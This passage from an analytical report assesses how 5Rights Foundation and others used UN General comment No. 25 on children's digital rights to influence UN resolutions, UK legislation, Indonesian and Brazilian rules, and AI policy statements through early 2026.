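The clearest case is paragraph 120, on courts. CRIN urged the Committee to recognise that online hearings can deprive children of personal contact and frustrate measures "built on developing relationships with the child", and the paragraph says this in almost the same words. Several people may have asked for each of the other changes, but the wording here leaves little doubt that this one came from CRIN. This is better evidence of influence than any available for the children's workshops, and it shows that the people around 5Rights did not write everything themselves. CRIN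 also asked the Committee to drop the vague term "known harms", but it remains in paragraph 96.

### The explanatory notes and the children's version

Neither 5Rights' explanatory notes nor its version for children has the comment's authority. In places the notes go well beyond the text the Committee adopted. Under paragraph 26, 5Rights says that companies should disable features whose risks might outweigh their benefits, such as direct messaging or sharing a live location, and that every service should be as safe as possible at first use. The second point is close to the "by default" wording that the Committee left out. Under paragraph 20, the notes repeat almost word for word CRIN's advice that children's participation should not be reduced to one-off consultations or confined to issues that adults define. That advice did not reach the comment. The steering group asked readers, especially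 in poorer countries, to send more examples.

For the children's version, *In our own words*, 5Rights consulted 215 children in 28 countries through virtual workshops and an online survey. Young people aged 11 to 17 wrote it. Webwise's copy is only a few pages long and admirably plain, but the simplifying changes some of the meaning. It says adults "must do what is best for children rather than themselves", whereas the comment makes children's best interests one primary consideration among others. It also says nobody should use children's personal information to make money, which is much broader than the comment's ban on commercial profiling. Children are told they should have privacy from their parents, but not that the Committee accepts proportionate monitoring. The children's version omits encryption, age verification and impact assessments.

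## How 5Rights has used the comment since 2021, and with what effect

After the Committee adopted the comment, 5Rights could cite a UN text it had helped write when it lobbied governments. How much that helped depended on whether governments accepted the text. The UN General Assembly, where states negotiate for themselves, was an early test.

### The General Assembly and the Global Digital Compact

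In 2021 and 2022 the UN General Assembly passed resolutions on disinformation, online violence and virtual schooling without citing the comment. According to Sylwander, the Assembly first cited it in resolution 78/187, adopted by consensus on 19 December 2023. In that resolution, member states called for ways to assess how digital laws and products affect children, and asked companies to build safety and privacy into any service children use, even one meant for adults. Sylwander sees principles in the resolution that 5Rights had long promoted, but does not identify any passage that 5Rights wrote.

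The Assembly "took note" of the comment, a phrase that signals neither approval nor disapproval in UN drafting, so Child Rights Connect overstated the result when it called it a "resounding political endorsement" of the comment. The substance of the resolution, which follows the comment closely, is better evidence of support.

Several governments objected even to this mention. Iran argued that general comments are "neither legally binding nor represent the official position of Member States", and that parents' rights and duties deserved respect. Nigeria dissociated itself from the reference, complaining that the draft treated children's privacy as an individual matter and ignored parents' right to supervise them. Iraq had reservations about children's capacity to consent to sharing personal information.

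Iran was right about the comment's legal status. Advocates reply that the comment is the authoritative reading of a treaty these states have already ratified. Nigeria's complaint is weaker because the Committee accepts proportionate monitoring. But Nigeria and the Committee do disagree, since the Committee exempts online counselling from parental consent.

The same dispute arose over the Global Digital Compact but ended differently. The Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. 5Rights, the Alana Institute (a Brazilian children's rights group) and others based their lobbying on the comment. They argued that governments should consult children, that companies should assess risks before launch, and that policy should cover education and expression as well as safety. Some states again objected to the comment's status and to its implications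 for parents, while business representatives warned about the cost of impact assessments.

In the final text, governments promised to protect children's rights in line with the Convention but did not mention the comment. They also weakened earlier wording on participation and design, although they broadened passages that had dealt only with protection. Sylwander credits the inclusion of children's rights to advocacy that 5Rights coordinated. The claim is plausible but rests largely on interviews and consultations with people in the field.

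### Naming the comment in British law

5Rights can influence legislation more directly in Britain, because Kidron can propose amendments in the House of Lords. She cited the comment there in February 2022 during debates on online safety. She also tried to write the comment into law through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, introduced in 2024.

Baroness Kidron's Amendment 41, in the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, would have required the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, to write a code of practice on using children's data to develop AI and to "have regard to" the Convention and the comment. Amendment 88, also on the UK Parliament website, would have required every organisation handling personal data to consider children's rights under both documents. Kidron also proposed a code for educational technology. Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Kidron debates involving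 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* includes a clause that appears to belong to that code. The clause also names the comment, and recognises parents' right to know how others use their children's data.

Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservative opposition, objected in January 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 15 Viscount Camrose contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act*, he supported the aim of Amendment 41 but did not want "explicit links to international frameworks" in UK legislation. He preferred a code based on British legal principles. Sylwander quotes an earlier speech in which the speaker, probably also Camrose, warned that such links could create "potential ambiguities".

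He had a point, since parts of the comment are loosely worded and were never meant to work as a statute. But a duty to have regard to a document is weak, and would have let the Commissioner depart from the text with good reason. Camrose's party was also divided. Baroness Harding, a Conservative who co-sponsored the amendment, argued that an earlier code on children's data had "driven real change" and that AI needed the same treatment.

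The government did not accept Kidron's code. Lord Vallance, the minister, instead promised to require the Commissioner to write a code on AI and automated decisions, which would include guidance on protecting children. At the bill's last stage in the Lords, the government then proposed its own clause on children (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments on Third Reading*, 2025). The clause requires online services that children are likely to use to consider "children's higher protection matters" when they design their data processing. Figueiredo (2025) reported in *UK data bill gets new provisions on abuse of intimate images* that the Lords added new provisions on children's data on 5 February.

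The new clause recognises that children have different needs at different ages, much as Amendment 88 did, but does not mention the comment. Kidron therefore won part of the protection she wanted, but not the citation. British regulators have been more willing to cite it. The Commissioner's office uses it in guidance, and the communications regulator Ofcom refers to it in its 2025 codes on protecting children. But campaigners told Sylwander that Ofcom does not think it has an explicit mandate to apply children's rights.

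### Indonesia's 2025 regulation

5Rights claims some of its clearest success in Indonesia. A 2024 amendment to the country's law on electronic transactions required the government to write rules protecting children online. The communications ministry held workshops with other ministries, consulted interested groups, and in May 2024 held a workshop with children.

5Rights worked with the ministry, local organisations and the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. 5Rights advised on policy, translated materials, helped with local consultation and worked with young advocates. Sylwander reports that 5Rights also contributed to the drafting. People involved told Sylwander that ideas from 5Rights' Child Online Safety Toolkit, a guide for policymakers, were visible in the result.

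The draft would have required companies to:

- assess the risks of their data processing and set privacy high by default;
- restrict profiling and the tracking of a child's location;
- design services to suit children's ages and avoid hidden persuasive techniques;
- provide clear complaint procedures and take responsibility for third parties.

The government enacted the rules in March 2025 as Government Regulation No. 17, known as PP Tunas. Its drafters drew on Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, similar rules in Ireland and California, and the European Union's data protection law. Officials also consulted the British Information Commissioner's office. Many of these models had links to 5Rights. Kidron had championed the British code, and the IEEE had based its 2021 standard for children's services on 5Rights' principles.

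The Indonesian regulation does not cite the comment. Advocates told Sylwander that they had drawn on it in their advice, which is plausible but hard to check against the regulation's text. Indonesia is therefore better evidence that 5Rights can influence a government than that the comment can. Advocates also reported problems in adapting the British code to Indonesian conditions.

The rules have since moved towards age limits. In January 2026 the ministry published a more detailed regulation for public consultation and received 362 submissions. It planned to bring the regulation into force in March 2026. The plan included tiered age limits, age verification and duties that depend on a service's risk, and platforms might have to remove underage accounts. Sylwander describes it as similar to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s but wider, because it also covers games and online shopping.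 Experts cautiously welcomed the design rules, but warned that relying on parental consent could fail vulnerable children. It is unclear whether the government considered children's right to participate when it set the age limits. The comment offers little support for such limits, since the Committee set no minimum age for social media.

### The African Union and Brazil

The African Union's Executive Council adopted a Child Online Safety and Empowerment Policy in 2024 that cites the comment. 5Rights was the main technical partner and helped with drafting, consultation and training officials. The policy has ten goals and proposes an oversight committee and training for regulators on subjects including AI. But it does not legally bind companies, and a model law for member states was still under discussion in early 2026. One African expert told Sylwander in 2024 that the comment was "a new thing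 in Africa" and might take years to become widely known.

Brazil went further, and the Alana Institute led the campaign there. In April 2024 the national council for children's rights adopted Resolution 245, which cites the comment several times and treats it as binding on how Brazil interprets the Convention. The resolution bans commercial profiling and targeted advertising to children. A law enacted in September 2025 also bans loot boxes (random prizes that players pay for in games), requires reliable age verification and gives the data protection authority power to punish companies.

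In the summary of the mapping study, Sylwander states that both the resolution and the law cite the comment, but the case study documents a citation only in the resolution. Brazil is still the strongest case of the comment influencing national rules, because officials named the comment as a reason for their actions. Alana organised its campaign around the comment's provisions and worked with the judiciary, so other groups can evidently use the text without 5Rights in charge. In Argentina, 5Rights supported the drafting of a child safety bill, but a change in politics stopped it.

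### Codes and statements on artificial intelligence

5Rights published its own Children and AI Design Code in 2025, the year Kidron failed to get a statutory code on children and AI. The 5Rights code can show companies what good practice might look like, but 5Rights, as a campaign group, cannot make them follow it.

5Rights has also worked through bodies with more authority. For the Council of Europe, it drafted a proposal for a child rights impact assessment designed for AI, and the Council's children's rights committee approved the proposal in December 2024. The assessment would cover an AI system's whole life, including design, and involve children. 5Rights also chairs an IEEE group writing a report on the ethics of engineering services for children, with the comment as a core source.

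The comment received its broadest recognition so far in January 2026, in a joint statement on AI and children's rights led by the Committee and the UN's telecommunications agency. Other signatories included UNICEF, UNESCO, the International Labour Organization and the UN human rights office. They cited the comment and applied its principles to AI, with recommendations on privacy by design, impact assessments and the duties of business. 5Rights was one of many outside contributors and co-signatories. The statement matters because the comment contains little specifically about AI. The main signatories were international bodies and experts rather than states, so the statement does not show that governments accept applying the comment to AI in this way.

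### The anniversary letter of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, 5Rights published *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary*, an open letter from 47 organisations and 11 individuals. Several signatories, including Kidron, Livingstone and Jaffé, had helped to produce the comment. Sophie Kiladze, who chairs the Committee, also signed. The signatories made ten demands of states and cited paragraphs of the comment to support almost all of them.

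| Demand | Authority cited |
|---|---|
| Protect everyone under 18 | Article 1 of the Convention |
| Cover every digital space children are likely to use or be affected by | Paragraph 4 |
| Make children's best interests a primary consideration | 12, 41 |
| Require age assurance for age-appropriate experiences | 114 |
| Mandate child rights impact assessments | 38 |
| Embed privacy and safety by design and default | 38, 70, 110 |
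| Prohibit practices likely to contribute to known harms | 96 |
| Ensure fair terms, reporting and remedies | 39, 44, 49, 70 |
| Mandate responsible business conduct, with children's participation | 35–39 |
| Establish effective enforcement | 37, 82, 114 |

5Rights' demand for impact assessments matches paragraph 38 well, but its demand for age assurance goes beyond paragraph 114, which covers only products and services that are illegal for children. A rule about services such as gambling sites does not by itself support checking ages on every service that might suit some children better than others. 5Rights could reasonably have argued for wider age checks on the basis of children's evolving capacities, but that would be an inference from the comment rather than something the Committee asked for.

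"By default" also goes beyond the wording of paragraph 70. The signatories call the comment "unambiguous" that responsibility lies "squarely with tech companies", but the paragraph they cite also puts duties on states.

None of the ten demands is for a minimum age for social media. In the letter, age assurance is meant to adapt a service to a child, not to keep the child out. The signatories neither endorse nor oppose a ban, and governments can use the comment while carrying one out. Australia's online safety regulator, for example, cites it in promising to protect privacy, explain decisions and involve children as it enforces the under-16 limit. Some experts Sylwander consulted feared that age checks would keep children from services they have a right to use.

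The signatories also claim a "solid evidence base" that age-appropriate design improves children's experiences. They cite a 2024 study by Wood on the impact of regulation, available from Digital Futures for Children, 5Rights' joint centre with the London School of Economics. Even if the study is sound, evidence that regulation works does not show that the comment led to it.

### What the impact studies measured

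In *The impact of General comment No. 25 in the UNCRC review process*, Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) examined the Committee's 79 reviews of states between 2021 and July 2025. They searched for the comment and related themes in reports from governments and other groups, in the Committee's questions and in its concluding observations. References increased over time, and by 2025 every review either cited the comment or dealt substantively with children's rights online.

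Coverage was stronger on online protection and data than on children's participation, unequal access, impact assessments, corporate accountability and remedies. The weaker areas include several of 5Rights' main demands. The result for 2025 also combines reviews that cited the comment with reviews that only discussed its subject. The Committee had already asked states about online sexual abuse before 2021.

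The reviews do show how charities can use the comment. In Egypt, a group called Maat for Peace told the Committee about a data breach affecting 72,000 children. The Committee then cited the comment when it recommended reparations and stronger privacy laws. The comment clearly affected the Committee's advice, but that is where one would most expect an effect, because the Committee wrote the comment. A recommendation also does not show that a government acted.

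For the much broader 2026 mapping study, Sylwander searched legal and policy databases, interviewed experts, held regional consultations and received 22 submissions from an open call. Uptake of the comment was uneven, and governments favoured protection over participation, access and free expression. Sylwander found little sign of the comment in rulings by national courts or international human rights courts. Of the 1,040 academic documents a search found, 266 cited it directly, which suggests that researchers have taken it up more readily than judges.

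The study was designed to find examples of influence rather than to test a representative sample of countries, and it relied mainly on English-language sources. Sylwander counted some cases as influence because participants said they had used the comment, even where the final law did not name it. This is reasonable, since a British advocate said the comment informs all of their positions even when they don't say so, but it also means that advocates are judging the success of their own work.

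The comment's effects are also difficult to separate from those of other causes, most clearly Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code. 5Rights Foundation's *The Data (Use and Access) Bill and children's data* (2024) traces the code to 2018, when Parliament legislated for it. The code came into force in September 2020, five months before the Committee adopted the comment. It has 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, and Ireland, the Netherlands, Canada and Indonesia have drawn on or taken inspiration from it. A foreign law that resembles the comment may therefore owe more to the British code. Kidron promoted both, so such a law could be a success for 5Rights even if the comment made no difference.

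Neither study is independent of the people it assesses. Both came from Digital Futures for Children, 5Rights funded the mapping study, and Livingstone, the comment's lead author, co-wrote the study of state reviews. Sylwander discloses the funding and reports many unfavourable findings, including the shortage of court rulings, so there is no reason to dismiss the work. The favourable judgements need more caution, especially the description of 5Rights as "catalytic".

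The Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, surveyed European governments about AI and children. Sylwander reports that 69% of those that responded recognised the comment as a relevant standard, while 77% cited the Convention. Most thought these frameworks were not enough on their own to address risks specific to AI. The survey shows that the comment is well known among the European officials who replied, but not that it changed their laws. Sylwander also notes that some countries have advanced children's rights online without relying on the comment, citing a 2025 comparison of eight jurisdictions by a children's rights centre in Chile and the Thomson Reuters Foundation.
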